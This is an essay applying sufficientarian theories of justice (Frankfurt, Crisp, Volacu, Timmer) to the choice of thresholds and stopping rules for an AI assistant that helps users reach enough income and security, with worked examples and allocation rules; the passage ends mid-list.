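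The list of combinations requires more judgments than three minimums, and an assistant trying to finish quickly would aim for whichever combination was easiest to reach, which may not be the one its user prefers. The list also makes it harder to measure how far a person is from having enough. The paper divides each good into a finite number of levels and counts the steps to the nearest combination on the list. If the designers divided income into steps of $50 instead of $100, an income gap would count for twice as many steps, while a savings gap would stay the same. This matters when the assistant has to choose which gap to work on, but the decision to stop depends only on whether the person has enough.

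### Equal means and unequal lives

Tomas, the second user, might reach $2,400 a month and still be much worse off than Ines. He might have two children to support, live in a city where rents are twice as high, or need taxis because he uses a wheelchair and the local buses have no ramps.

*Sufficientarian Grading Rules and Rankings* includes the condition that whether a combination of goods counts as enough can't depend on who has it. The goods in that paper are capabilities, the things a person is able to do or be, so the condition is less harsh than it looks when people's needs differ. It is reasonable to require that everyone be able to get to work, but the same bus fare may not make that possible for everyone. A designer who sets the threshold in money can meet the condition in spirit by first adjusting the money for differences in need.

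The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) adjusts income for household size, which accounts for children. The adjustment assumes that a household shares its income, so DWP assigns a woman whose husband keeps the bank card the same income as him. Subtracting housing costs accounts for the largest difference in local prices, but not for higher food or fuel prices.

Disability is harder to account for. The Below Average Resources measure uses the disability benefits a person receives as an estimate of her extra costs. If an assistant used this method and its user had never claimed a benefit worth $300 a month, it would record her extra costs as zero. If she then claimed the benefit, her income would rise by $300, but the assistant would subtract $300 for her presumed costs, and her recorded resources would not change. The assistant would therefore have no reason, by this measure, to help her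 claim. Plain income has the opposite problem, because it would count the whole $300 as a gain even if she spent it all on taxis she needed because of her disability.

Adjustments like these try to make a resource threshold better reflect how well people live. Setting the threshold in terms of well-being would seem more direct. Volacu (2017), in *Maximization, Slotean Satisficing, and Theories of Sufficientarian Justice*, compares the two kinds of threshold in a pair of cases that differ only in how much there is to share.

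Volacu's two cases, Resource plenitude and Resource scarcity, involve the same three people, with 60 units of resources in the first and 40 in the second. Each person gets one unit of well-being from each unit of resources, but Alice wants no more than 30 units and Brian wants no more than 10. Extra units don't improve their well-being overall, because having more than they think moderate bothers them as much as the goods please them. Charlie always benefits from more.

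| Units available | Rule | Alice | Brian | Charlie | Resulting well-being |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 20 units of resources each | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20, 10, 20 |
| 60 | Well-being of 20, worst off first | 25 | 10 | 25 | 25, 10, 25 |
| 40 | As many people content as possible | 30 | 10 | 0 | 30, 10, 0 |
| 40 | As many people as possible at a well-being of 20 | 20 | 0 | 20 | 20, 0, 20 |
| 40 | Well-being of 20, worst off first | 15 | 10 | 15 | 15, 10, 15 |

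With 60 units, a resource threshold of 20 gives everyone 20 units, but Brian's last ten don't benefit him. Moving them to Alice and Charlie, as in the second row, makes both better off and nobody worse off. Any other split of those ten units between Alice and Charlie would satisfy the second rule equally well. Volacu considers this a strong reason against setting thresholds in resources.

The objection has less force against an assistant that acts only with its user's agreement, because Brian can turn the extra units down. His case is realistic, since a nun who has taken a vow of poverty is in much the same position. She could also decline offers, but the assistant would keep bringing them if it kept recording her as short of income. Users therefore need to be able to close a shortfall by saying they want no more.

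With only 40 units, two of the well-being thresholds do worse, because each leaves one person with nothing. If enough means contentment, Charlie gets nothing because no level would make him content. A common threshold of 20 in well-being gives Brian nothing, since he can't reach it however much he receives. Volacu objects that each rule penalizes someone for a temperament he didn't choose. He prefers the rule in the last row, which keeps the common threshold but helps the worst off first, as Crisp would.

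Much of the trouble here comes from trying to get as many people as possible over the threshold, not from what the threshold measures. If the designers helped the worst off first under a threshold in *resources*, each person would get 13⅓ units, and the only loss would be the 3⅓ that Brian can't use. But Volacu points out that a threshold of contentment gives Charlie no level to fall short of, so even a rule that favours the worst off needs a standard from somewhere else to determine how badly off he is.

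Brian's case also poses a bigger problem for a stopping rule than for a theory of justice. In Volacu's cases, the units Brian can't use go to someone else, but an assistant told to continue until his well-being reaches 20 would never finish. A rule with a well-being threshold therefore needs a second stopping condition for when nothing more the assistant can do would help.

An assistant also can't look up how well off a user is, whereas Volacu can stipulate this for his three people. *Sufficientarian Grading Rules and Rankings* classes levels of welfare as private information that must be elicited from people, and a user who wanted more help would have a reason to understate her welfare. Money and job openings leave records, so the practical compromise is to set the threshold in means, adjust it for the costs of children, housing and disability, and let the user correct the result in either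 direction.

### Security over time

A person who has enough this year may not have enough next year. Consider a hypothetical roofer, Pavel, and a threshold of $20,000 a year. He earns $28,000 in three years out of four and $12,000 in the fourth, when bad weather or a slump in building reduces his work. An assistant that used his average income of $24,000 would stop helping him, while one that used his current income would stop in every good year without anticipating the bad one.

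If Pavel has a one-in-four chance of a bad year each year, whatever happened the year before, his chance of getting through four years without one is 0.75⁴, or about 32 percent. His chance of at least one bad year is about 68 percent.

Official measures of lasting poverty would usually miss Pavel, because he repeatedly moves in and out of low income. DWP counts people as having a persistently low income if they are below its line in at least three of four survey rounds. With a one-in-four chance each year, Pavel would meet that test about 5 percent of the time. The test is designed to find people who stay poor. DWP introduced these statistics because a one-year survey can't distinguish them from people who only pass through low income.

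Bad years also tend to come together, since the effects of a lost contract or an injury can last. Suppose that after a bad year Pavel has an even chance of another, and that one year in four is still bad in the long run. His chance of at least one bad year in a four-year period then falls to about 57 percent, but his bad spells last two years on average, so he would need twice the savings.

A reserve would help him most. A pay rise of $2,000 a year would still leave him at $14,000 in a bad year, $6,000 below the threshold. Savings of $8,000 would cover the whole gap once, and he could replace them from his surplus in the next good year. If he began with $8,000 and rebuilt it whenever he could, he would run short only when two bad years came in a row. If each year is independent of the others, his chance of running short within four years is about 16 percent, compared with 68 percent if he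 saved nothing. This suggests that the chance of staying above the threshold for the next few years, counting what a person can draw on, is a better measure of security than months of spending.

Since that chance never reaches 100 percent, the assistant has to keep watching after it has stopped trying to add more. DWP found that moves into and out of low income were closely linked to changes in earnings, benefits and the amount of paid work in the household, so these are sensible things to watch. If Pavel's bank deposits stop in March, the assistant shouldn't wait for the annual figure.

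Monitoring is least reliable for the users who most need it. DWP reports that people on low incomes are more likely than others to drop out of the survey it relies on. If users behave similarly, those who stop opening the app will include many who have lost a job or cancelled their phone contract, and an assistant that treated inactivity as a sign that all was well would be wrong about them. Some users will also object to an AI reading their bank statements for years after it has finished helping them. They can reasonably switch the monitoring off, but they then have to notice a new shortfall themselves and ask for help.

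### When enough depends on what others have

In *On Inequality*, Frankfurt warned that people who are much better off have "a serious advantage" that they may use to gain improper influence over elections and regulation. When Louis Jacobson asked him about campaign finance for Princeton's alumni magazine, he said that the people who could reform it were the ones who enjoyed the competitive advantage. These concerns are consistent with his doctrine, since a person can have too little influence *because* others have so much money. Power, prestige and competitive advantage are positional goods, so how much of them is enough depends on how much other people have.

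Income can work like this too, to a degree. Suppose that a person needs $10,000 a year for things whose cost has nothing to do with other people, plus some share, *b*, of the average income, because rents rise with local pay and employers expect applicants to own whatever most applicants own. The numbers that follow are illustrations. The threshold is then

threshold = 10,000 + *b* × average income.

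If everyone had exactly the threshold amount, the average would equal the threshold, so the threshold would be $10,000 ÷ (1 − *b*). That is $20,000 when *b* is 0.5 and $100,000 when *b* is 0.9, although each person's basic costs are the same in both cases.

The value of *b* also affects how long incomes take to settle. Suppose everyone starts at $10,000 and their assistants raise them to the current threshold once a year. When *b* is 0.5, incomes rise to $15,000, then $17,500, then $18,750, and the remaining gap to $20,000 halves each year. When *b* is 0.9, incomes rise to $19,000 in the first year but only reach about $68,600 after ten years. Throughout that time, each assistant would find its user below the threshold because the other assistants had raised their own users' incomes. When *b* is 1, the threshold is always $10,000 above the average, so no amount of money, however it was distributed,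 could put everyone above it.

Rich people push the threshold up for everyone else. If *b* is 0.5 and half the population has $100,000 each, everyone in the other half needs about $46,700 to have enough. They would need $20,000 if nobody had more than the threshold. A rule like Ines's, which lets people get as rich as they like, can therefore enlarge the shortfalls that assistants have to close.

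The designers' choice of average matters because a threshold tied to the mean rises whenever a poor person's income rises, while one tied to the median may not. The British low-income line, for example, is 60% of the median. If the median were $40,000, the line would be $24,000. Raising everyone below the line to $24,000 would not change the median, and so would not move the line, provided that the money didn't come from people around the middle.

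*Sufficientarian Grading Rules and Rankings* imposes a condition called separability, under which one person's holdings can't affect whether another has enough. This excludes any threshold that depends on an average. An assistant using such a threshold would have to look at other users' holdings to decide when to stop helping one user.

Thresholds based on rank are harder still, because not everyone can meet them. If having enough opportunity meant being in the top fifth of applicants, four fifths would always fall short, however well the assistants coached them. Few designers would set such a threshold deliberately, but they could introduce one by accident, as with Ines's ten openings. If a thousand users in her town took the same evening course, each could qualify for the same ten openings, and each assistant would record that its user had enough, even though at most ten could get the jobs.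 A threshold that required a good *chance* of getting a job would expose the problem, since a thousand people competing for ten jobs have an average chance of at most 1 percent.

Everyone can have enough savings to get through three months without work, or enough income for food and heating, as long as the economy can supply them. Everyone can have the skills to do a front-desk job. If the income threshold rises with the mean, everyone can still reach it at once when *b* is below 1, though it may be out of reach in practice if *b* is close to 1. Everyone can have enough opportunity only if the number of jobs or places grows with the number of people who want them. Applicants can't all have an edge over one another, and workers can't all be protected by seniority that works only because others would lose their jobs first.

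A designer can find substitutes for some of these goods. Most people who want a place in the top fifth want it because they want a decent job, so the designer could base the threshold on having such a job instead. Political influence has no obvious substitute of this kind. Frankfurt argued that legislatures, regulators and courts should discourage the anti-democratic tendencies that exceptional wealth creates, and an assistant can't do that by adding to its user's savings.

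## Where to set the threshold

The designers of Ines's assistant set her income threshold at $2,400 a month. If they had chosen $2,500, the assistant would have moved on from the front-desk job to the better one across town. Philosophers and social researchers have several methods for choosing such a threshold, and these methods give very different results.

### Needs, contentment and compassion

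A threshold based on basic needs is usually the lowest. The World Bank's line for extreme poverty, which it raised in 2025 to $3.00 per person a day in 2021 prices, comes to about $91 a month. An assistant that used this line would help almost no one in Ines's town. The advantage of this kind of threshold is that an outsider can check whether some basic needs are met. Timmer (2021), in *Thresholds in Distributive Justice*, gives the example of having enough food to be well nourished.

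Crisp thinks a threshold based on needs is too low. He imagines a society of very wealthy people with a poor minority whose needs, basic and otherwise, are all satisfied. He would still want some money to go from the rich to the poor, even if the poor spent it on things they didn't need.

Frankfurt's standard of contentment is more demanding. Timmer points out that it contains two standards, actual contentment and reasonable contentment. Timmer calls the first a natural threshold, because it is a fact someone could discover, and the second a political one, because it depends on what people owe each other. An assistant could apply the first standard by asking Ines whether she is content. To apply the second, it would need a view about what someone in her position can reasonably expect, and she might not share that view.

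Crisp set his threshold at eighty years of high-quality life after worrying that his intuitions about Beverly Hills were parochial. If the impartial spectator knew of trillions of beings elsewhere whose lives were far better than the best lives on Earth, she might feel compassion even for the Super-rich. Crisp finds this hard to answer, and says only that his own intuition, on reflection, is that eighty good years are enough for any being. A designer can't derive a monthly income from this figure alone. An assistant helping a thirty-five-year-old would have to predict whether she was on course for eighty good years, and it would probably learn more from her health and her pension than from her current pay.

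### Pressure, citizenship and public budgets

Axelsen and Nielsen (2015), in *Sufficiency as Freedom from Duress*, hold that justice requires everyone to be free from significant pressure against succeeding in each of the central areas of human life. They reject a single scale such as welfare and think that what counts as enough differs between areas. An assistant built on their view would check in each area whether a lack of means was getting in the user's way. Ines's pay might cover her rent and food and still leave her unable to refuse shifts that keep her from ever seeing her friends. The assistant would then look for better hours, since a higher-paid job with worse hours would not help.

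Elizabeth Anderson argued in "What Is the Point of Equality?" (1999) that people are entitled to whatever they need to escape oppressive relationships and take part in society as equal citizens, at work as well as in politics. An assistant using this standard would check whether Ines could quit if her manager harassed her. With twelve suitable openings and three months' savings, she probably could, so her standing depends more on opportunity and security than on another $50 a month. It also depends partly on how other people treat her, which an assistant can't control.

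Neither account gives a sum of money, but the UK's Minimum Income Standard does. Researchers at Loughborough University have published it since 2008 with support from the Joseph Rowntree Foundation, an anti-poverty charity. They bring together groups of people from the same kind of household, such as parents or pensioners, and ask each group to agree on what such a household needs for a minimum acceptable standard of living. The groups go through the budget item by item and include the cost of taking part in society as well as food, clothes and shelter. Experts check the lists for things like nutrition and heating, and the researchers price the items.

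In the 2025 edition, a single person needed to earn £30,500 a year before tax, and a couple with two children needed £74,000 between them. A full-time job at the adult minimum wage paid about £23,800. An assistant using this standard would therefore try to raise the income of a single person in that job by about £6,700 a year.

Because the total comes from a list of items, people can dispute it item by item. In 2012, groups of parents added a car to the family budget because they did not think families could manage with public transport. A designer could remove the car for a user who lives beside a tram stop. But the groups' idea of a minimum depends on what is normal around them, so the standard rises as ordinary life becomes more expensive.

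### Whether extra income stops helping

If income stopped improving people's lives at some level, a designer could put the threshold there. For years, many people believed that this happened at $75,000 a year. The figure comes from Daniel Kahneman and Angus Deaton's *High Income Improves Evaluation of Life but Not Emotional Well-Being* (2010), which analysed more than 450,000 responses to a daily survey of Americans in 2008 and 2009. Respondents rated their lives on a ladder from 0 to 10 and said whether they had felt a lot of happiness, enjoyment, worry, sadness or stress the day before. Their feelings improved with household income only up to about $75,000, which is roughly $110,000 in 2025 prices, but their ladder ratings kept rising beyond that.

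Matthew Killingsworth found no income level at which either day-to-day happiness or life satisfaction stopped rising. For *Experienced Well-Being Rises with Income, Even above $75,000 per Year* (2021), he used a phone app to ask 33,391 employed American adults, at random moments, how they felt right then. They gave about 1.7 million answers on a continuous scale from very bad to very good. Average happiness rose in proportion to the logarithm of income, as steeply above $80,000 as below it.

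A logarithmic relationship means that each doubling of income goes with the same gain. An extra $1,000 makes about four times as much difference to someone on $25,000 as to someone on $100,000, but it makes some difference at every income.

Killingsworth and Kahneman then reanalysed the app data with Barbara Mellers, who acted as a neutral third party, in *Income and Emotional Well-Being* (2023). They found a plateau only among roughly the unhappiest fifth of people, whose happiness stopped rising with income at about $100,000. Among happier people it kept rising, and among the happiest it rose faster above that level. The yes-or-no questions in the 2010 study identified unhappy people well but couldn't distinguish the fairly happy from the very happy, which explains why that study showed a plateau for everyone.

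"Income and emotional well-being: A conflict resolved" suggests that some kinds of misery, such as heartbreak or bereavement, remain after money has relieved what it can. This makes the threshold awkward for a designer, because an assistant that stopped where income stopped helping would stop raising the incomes of its unhappiest users at about $100,000 but keep enriching the happiest. The effects are also small. On a 100-point scale, the typical person in a household on $250,000 was about five points happier than the typical person in one on $15,000.

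Killingsworth later compared the life satisfaction of the app's users with that of millionaires and billionaires from other surveys in *Money and Happiness* (2024). The gap between the wealthy and people on $70,000 to $80,000 was nearly three times as large as the gap between that middle group and people on low incomes. The samples differ, and the rich groups were small and perhaps unusual, but the results don't suggest a ceiling.

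All of this work compares people with different incomes, and happier people may earn more. Experiments avoid this problem. For *Wealth Redistribution Promotes Happiness* (2022), Ryan Dwyer and Elizabeth Dunn studied an experiment in which two rich donors gave $10,000 to each of 200 people in seven countries. Over six months, recipients were happier than a comparison group who got nothing. The gain in happiness was three times as large in poorer countries as in richer ones, but it was still detectable among people with household incomes of up to about $123,000.

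A larger American trial gave 1,000 people on low incomes $1,000 a month for three years and gave 2,000 others $50 a month. *Does Income Affect Health?* (Miller et al., 2024) found that stress fell and mental health improved in the first year, but these effects then faded. The participants' incomes were well below most of the levels in this section. An assistant that tracked only their mood might have concluded after two years that extra money did not help them, although they could still spend it on rent and medical care.

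The evidence therefore fits a gradual decline in the value of extra income better than a cutoff beyond which extra income has no value. O'Neill and colleagues claim that income does little once people have met their needs, which is reasonable if it means that each extra dollar does less. But Ines, who has about $29,000 a year after tax, is far below any plateau that researchers have reported.

### Groups that chose an income floor

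People could also choose the level together. John Rawls argued that people who didn't know their own place in society would choose to make the worst-off group as well off as possible. Norman Frohlich and Joe Oppenheimer tested this and described the results in their book *Choosing Justice* (1992). Groups of five students in the United States, Canada and Poland discussed four principles and tried to agree on one, without knowing which income class they would be in. The experimenters then assigned each student to a class at random and paid them a dollar for every $10,000 of that class's yearly income.

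Of 81 groups, 63 chose to maximize average income with a floor that nobody could fall below. Ten chose to maximize the average with no floor, seven chose a limit on the gap between rich and poor, and one chose Rawls's principle. Frohlich and Oppenheimer saw the most popular choice as a compromise between protecting the poor and rewarding people who produce more.

Groups that wanted a floor had to name a dollar amount, and not all of them chose the same one. One example the students worked through shows how much the choice depends on the alternatives. Each column lists the yearly incomes of five classes in a possible society.

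| Class | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | $32,000 | $28,000 | $31,000 | $21,000 |
| Medium high | $27,000 | $22,000 | $24,000 | $20,000 |
| Medium | $24,000 | $20,000 | $21,000 | $19,000 |
| Medium low | $13,000 | $17,000 | $16,000 | $16,000 |
| Low | $12,000 | $13,000 | $14,000 | $15,000 |
| Average | $21,600 | $20,000 | $21,200 | $18,200 |

With a floor of $12,000 or less, a group that maximizes the average picks A. With a floor above $12,000 and up to $14,000, it picks C, which lowers average income by only $400. With a floor of $15,000, it has to pick D, and the average falls by another $3,000. So a group might reasonably stop at $14,000 without believing that anything special happens to a person at that income.

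The experiments support having a floor much more than they support any particular level. The participants were students, the stakes were a few dollars, and the experimenters made up the incomes. But the groups showed that people who disagree about justice can still agree on a level for the floor.

### Whether any level stands out

In a passage that Crisp quotes, Richard Arneson doubts that anyone can pick out a level at which a person has enough, "not even a broad thick line". Arthur Ripstein had proposed distributing resources so that everyone has enough for meaningful agency. As Timmer reports, Arneson answered that agency comes in degrees and that no single level of it gives rise to claims of justice. Crisp appeals to compassion in reply to Arneson, but his uncertainty about the trillions of better-off beings suggests that compassion doesn't fix the level by itself.

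Timmer distinguishes between the objection that a threshold exists but nobody can say exactly where, and the objection that nothing changes at any level, so there is no threshold to find. Uncertainty about a threshold's location can be a sensible reason to stop early. If there is no threshold, we can still choose a stopping point, but we can't justify it by pointing to a change at that level. The evidence on income seems to fit the second objection better.

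To answer the second complaint, Timmer first restates sufficientarianism as three claims. The *continuum claim* is that at least two of the ranges that matter to justice lie on one scale, such as incomes below and above $2,400. The *priority claim* is that we have reasons to put benefits in some ranges before benefits in others, and that these reasons don't derive from a further goal. The *deficiency claim* is that lower ranges have more priority. Prioritarians reject the priority claim because they think the weight of a benefit declines smoothly and no range is special. Rawls accepts it but rejects the continuum claim, because he gives basic liberties priority over different goods, such as opportunity and income.

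Timmer then argues that the trouble comes from the priority claim. Under Rawls's theory, a person also suddenly loses priority once their liberties are secure. Anyone who ranks several goods faces the same problem, so critics can't treat it as a defect specific to thresholds.

This reply works only against some critics. Rawls can say that freedom of speech does something for people that income doesn't, which gives him a reason to rank them. No similar difference in kind separates $2,399 from $2,401. Timmer replies that benefits of the same kind are easier to compare, but comparing these two amounts makes the difference look trivial. He also concedes that his argument doesn't apply to views with a single measure of value and no thresholds, including prioritarianism in its usual form, though he considers those views unattractive.

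His second answer is that a political threshold doesn't have to match a natural break. It is justified if the most plausible account of what people owe each other includes it. That gives the two sides a better question to argue about, but a designer who relies on this answer has to show that an account with a threshold is better than one without.

A stopping rule can also use a threshold that is merely instrumental. In *Thresholds in Distributive Justice*, Timmer mentions a threshold at the point beyond which further benefits to people no longer reduce crime. A designer could derive one by comparing the benefit of more help with what the user gives up to get it. Suppose each further search would raise a user's income by $100 a month but take up an evening, which she values as much as a 4 percent rise in income. Searching is worthwhile until her income reaches $2,500 a month, where $100 is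 4 percent. The assistant has a reason to stop there even though how much income matters to her doesn't change abruptly at that level.

This method's weakness is that the threshold depends on how much of the work the user does. If the assistant did nearly everything and the user's share of the work were worth only 1 percent of her income, the threshold would be $10,000 a month.

### Whether the exact number matters

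One of Timmer's replies to the complaint that nobody can locate the threshold is that day and night are different even though there is no particular minute at which one becomes the other. This shows that vagueness doesn't make the distinction between enough and too little meaningless, but a town can't use it to decide when to switch on its street lamps. The town has to pick a time, which it can do without much argument because being ten minutes early or late does little harm.

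Timmer's other article makes the related point that we often need to know only which range someone is in. He observes that after the tsunami of December 2004, nobody needed a precise definition of basic needs to see that many people in Indonesia and Sri Lanka had lost access to food and housing. This works well for an aid agency deciding where to start, but it is less helpful to an AI assistant deciding when to stop, because every user it helps out of clear insufficiency then passes through a range where nobody is sure whether they have enough.

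For that range, Timmer suggests treating people as if they were below the threshold, putting the burden of proof on whoever says they have enough, or leaving it to the discretion of the person in charge. Suppose reasonable people place Ines's threshold anywhere from $2,200 to $2,600. Under the first suggestion, the assistant keeps going until she reaches $2,600, so the top of the range becomes the real threshold, and a critic can ask why it isn't $2,650. Timmer accepts that some arbitrariness will remain and thinks public policy can tolerate it. Unlike most public agencies, an assistant can also ask each user in the uncertain range whether she wants it to carry on.

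The exact threshold often makes no difference to the outcome, because real opportunities have gaps between them. Any floor above $12,000 and up to $14,000 led to society C. Similarly, with any income threshold above $2,080 and up to $2,450, the AI would have led Ines to the front-desk job and stopped there. With thousands of users, though, some will have options just above or below any threshold, and how to treat these close cases is a separate problem.

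Timmer also says there are sometimes good reasons for a specific level, as when a value can be completely satisfied. Huseby (2017), in *Sufficient Autonomy and Satiable Reasons*, agrees that such satiable values are very useful for fixing a threshold, but his criticism of Liam Shields shows how high that threshold can be. Shields holds that people should have sufficient autonomy, meaning enough ability to live by their own authentic judgments. A person can be completely free from coercion, but she can always have more options and become better at weighing them. Huseby allows that at some point further options make no practical difference to how she lives. That point is far beyond ten job openings, and by the time she reaches it she has so many options that there may be no reason left to give her more.

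The alternative is to set the threshold at a lower amount of autonomy, which then needs some other justification. Huseby considers the suggestion that people have enough autonomy when we can respect their answer to whether they want more. He objects that severely oppressed people can answer that question perfectly well. A user's ability to tell her assistant to stop is therefore poor evidence that she has enough choices.

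When no value determines the threshold, Timmer turns to a fair procedure as a last resort. The threshold is legitimate if citizens chose it through fair democratic procedures and can challenge it later, even though another number would have done as well. The Minimum Income Standard and the experimental groups come closer to this than a product team choosing $2,400 in a meeting, although neither involves a vote.

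### More than one threshold

Huseby has also suggested that sufficientarians need two thresholds, an idea Hickey (2023) explains in *Sufficiency, Limits, and Multi-Threshold Views*. It is especially important for people to reach the lower one. The upper one may be much higher, and questions of justice stop arising only above it. This avoids the embarrassing result that someone barely over the lower threshold has no more claim to help than a billionaire. An assistant could work hard for users below the lower threshold, offer occasional suggestions to those between the two, and stop at the upper one.

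Hickey thinks that a theory with one threshold needs little extra justification to add another, since it already has to defend thresholds in general. This is true for the objection that thresholds don't exist, but the objection about where a threshold is set applies to each one separately, so a designer who uses two has to defend both numbers. Each number matters less than a single threshold would, though, because crossing it makes a smaller difference to how the assistant treats the user.

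Huseby reports Gustaf Arrhenius's suggestion that prioritarianism is really a view with many small shifts in the weight given to benefits, and that a view with one shift is a minimal version of it. A designer who kept adding thresholds to make each one less arbitrary would end up close to prioritarianism, except that a stopping rule still needs a final threshold.

Cholewa (2024), in *Sufficient Level and Beverly Hills*, proposes two thresholds, one fixed and one that moves. Suppose the fixed threshold is at a welfare level of 25, and a society's worst-off group is at 30 and its best-off at 50. Everyone has enough by the fixed threshold. The moving threshold might be at 40, and people below it get some priority, but not absolute priority. Once everyone passes 40, it rises to 45, and so on towards equality. The moving threshold gives weight to undeserved inequality among people who are all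 doing well, but an assistant that had to satisfy it could keep working as long as any inequality remained.

Cholewa applies the moving threshold only to people whom it makes sense to compare. In a version of Beverly Hills where the Rich and the Super-rich live in separate worlds and know nothing of each other, he thinks the Rich have no priority. He also says that comparing Switzerland with Sierra Leone would not help us decide where to set a minimum wage. A developer whose assistant has users in both countries would have to decide whose incomes should affect whose threshold.

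### One level or a personal one

With a single threshold, each user can see that the rule treats her like everyone else. On Frankfurt's view, the threshold varies from person to person. This suits a mountaineer who needs equipment and a nun who needs almost nothing, but it also allows expensive tastes to raise the threshold. Ronald Dworkin (1981) imagined Louis, who deliberately cultivates a taste for costly things and is then less satisfied than others on the same income. If having enough meant being satisfied, Louis could get more help by cultivating such tastes.

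Whether a higher threshold for Louis is unfair depends on who pays for his assistant. If he pays and its work takes nothing from anyone else, the threshold is his own affair. If a public service provides the assistant and other people are waiting, the help that goes toward his wine could have gone toward someone's rent. Costs from children, disability or local prices are different from the cost of wine, because the user needs the extra money to reach the same standard as others.

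People who expect too little are harder to notice because they don't ask for anything. The economist Amartya Sen has argued that people in lasting deprivation often adjust their desires to what seems possible, so their contentment hides how badly off they are. A nun with a vow of poverty and a widow who has grown used to heating one room may both tell an assistant that they have enough. The assistant could tell each of them once what she could have and how easily she could get it. The nun will probably decline, and the widow may discover that she wants a warm bedroom. If the widow also declines, the assistant should accept her answer, because she is entitled to refuse and it can't reliably tell resignation from a settled preference.

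Crisp considers a more extreme version of the problem, in which a contented dog's welfare is at 3 and 1,000 humans in considerable pain are at 6. With a common threshold of 5, giving the dog better biscuits takes priority over relieving the humans' pain. Crisp is prepared to take this result seriously. He also mentions Jeff McMahan's alternative, which is to judge each individual by a standard appropriate to it, so that a happy dog isn't unfortunate at all. Applying such a standard to individual people would be dangerous if an assistant based it on how someone's life had gone so far, because the widow would then get a lower threshold for having had a worse life.

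There is a way to use people's own views without taking each at face value. In *The Poverty Line* (1977), Theo Goedhart and colleagues started from survey answers about the smallest income that a household would need to make ends meet. Richer people tend to name larger amounts. Suppose, as an illustration, that

stated minimum = $1,200 + 0.5 × own monthly income.

Someone with an income of $1,600 says she needs $2,000, and someone with $4,000 says he needs $3,200. On a straight line between these two answers, stated need equals income at $2,400. People below that level say they need more than they have, and people above it say they could manage on less, so $2,400 is a natural candidate for the threshold. The method corrects for the tendency of the poor to ask for little and the rich to ask for a lot, but not for a whole population that has learned to expect too little. A designer would also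 need separate calculations for different kinds of households.

The remaining choice is who sets the threshold. The user knows her own aims but may be someone like Louis or the widow. A developer can act quickly and adjust the level as evidence comes in, but it has a financial interest in where the level is set. If it earns money from each hour of use, it gains from a high threshold, and if it charges a flat fee, it saves computing costs with a low one. A public body has a better claim to set a level for everyone, especially when public money pays for the help, provided that people can challenge its decision. But it will know little about any particular user.

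These roles can be combined. A public budget could supply the starting level for each kind of household, the developer could adjust it for local prices and documented needs, and the user could lower it at any time. She could also raise it, at her own expense if others were waiting for help. Ines could then have told her assistant that $2,400 was too little because she wanted to send money to her mother, and it would have kept looking.

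## Choosing between people when not everyone can have enough

A service with thousands of users has to share out its computing time, its money and the hours of any human experts it employs. Equal shares can be the worst way to do this. In Frankfurt's example, ten people each need five units of food or medicine to live, and only forty units exist. Giving everyone four units would save nobody.

Frankfurt then supposed that there were forty-one units, so that eight people can have five each and one unit is left. In "Equality as a Moral Ideal", he rejected the seemingly obvious view that one of the two people with nothing should get it. A person with one unit will die just as a person with none will, and the unit could do harm, since a small dose of a medicine may be toxic and a little food may only prolong starvation. So giving resources to people who have less than enough doesn't always make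 them better off, and it isn't always wrong for someone to have more than enough while others have too little.

An expert's time can be useless to someone who gets less of it than they need. Suppose a lawyer needs five hours to stop an eviction, and ten users face eviction in a week when the service has forty-one hours of her time. After eight cases, her last hour wouldn't help either of the other two users, so she might as well spend it checking a lease for one of the eight. But if a court would postpone one of the remaining evictions until the following week, that hour could count toward the five she needs for that case.

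### Four rules

Let *x* be a person's level of means, *t* the threshold and *s* her shortfall, max(0, *t* − *x*). Σ means the sum over everyone.

| Rule | What the assistant tries to do |
|---|---|
| Headcount | Make the number of people with *x* ≥ *t* as large as possible |
| Total shortfall | Make Σ *s* as small as possible |
| Weighted shortfall | Make Σ *s*² as small as possible |
| Lexical priority | Make Σ *s*² as small as possible, and consider gains above the threshold, Σ max(0, *x* − *t*), only to break ties |

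Squaring each shortfall before adding them up is one simple way to favour the worst off. Reducing a shortfall from 8 to 7 lowers the total by 15, while reducing one from 1 to 0 lowers it by 1. The lexical rule could also start from either of the other two scores.

Suppose the threshold is 10. A has 9 and could gain 1, B has 2 and could gain 5, and the assistant has time to help only one of them.

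| Who gets help | A | B | People with enough | Total shortfall | Sum of squared shortfalls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 9 | 2 | 0 | 9 | 65 |
| A | 10 | 2 | 1 | 8 | 64 |
| B | 9 | 7 | 0 | 4 | 10 |

Under the headcount rule, the assistant helps A. Under both shortfall rules it helps B, and it also helps B under lexical priority because nobody is above the threshold. The two shortfall rules can lead to different choices in other cases. If someone at 5 could gain 4 and B could gain only 3, helping the person at 5 would reduce the total shortfall more, but helping B would reduce the sum of squared shortfalls by 39 instead of 24.

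In practice, the headcount rule would usually make the worst-off users wait longest, because they cost the most to bring up to the threshold. A developer that judged its assistant by the share of users with enough would reward it for raising someone from $2,390 a month to $2,400, but not for raising someone else from $900 to $2,000.

But the shortfall rules give bad answers in Frankfurt's case. If ten people get four units each, each is one unit short, so the total shortfall is 10. If eight people get five units each and two get none, those two are each five units short, so the total is again 10. The total-shortfall rule therefore ranks letting everyone die and saving eight equally. The weighted rule is worse, because the sum of squares is 10 for equal shares and 50 for saving eight, so it ranks the equal shares that kill everyone higher.

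Measuring the shortfall in food is a mistake, because someone with four units is no closer to surviving than someone with none. If the score were based on survival instead, every rule in the table would result in saving the eight. Designers should likewise score the lawyer's hours by the evictions she stops, though they can usually score income in dollars.

Chung later proposed a single theory, prospect utilitarianism, meant to handle shortages like Frankfurt's. The theory, set out in *Welfarism and continuity in ethical theory* (2025), adds up everyone's utility but takes the shape of each person's utility curve from Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's psychology of gains and losses. Below the threshold, the curve gets steeper as a person approaches it, so concentrating help tends to score better than spreading it. A simple curve of this shape scores each person at minus the square root of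 her shortfall. In Frankfurt's case, equal shares then score −10 and saving eight people scores about −4.5. With A and B, helping B scores better, by 1.1 to 1, but if B could gain only 4 units rather than 5, the assistant would help A. That choice is hard to defend if the units are income and all of them are useful to B.

### What the headcount rule assumes

In the example of A and B, few people would choose A. Alcantud, Mariotti and Veneziani (2022), in *Sufficientarianism*, show what someone who does choose A has to believe. They measure everyone's well-being on a scale from 0 to 1 and prove that the headcount rule is the only complete and consistent way to rank outcomes that satisfies four axioms:

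- *Monotonicity*: if some people gain and nobody loses, the outcome doesn't get worse.
- *Separability*: people who are equally well off in two outcomes make no difference to which outcome is better.
- *Prioritarian threshold*: there is some level such that it is better for everyone to be exactly at it than for one person to be below it while all the others share any other level, however high.
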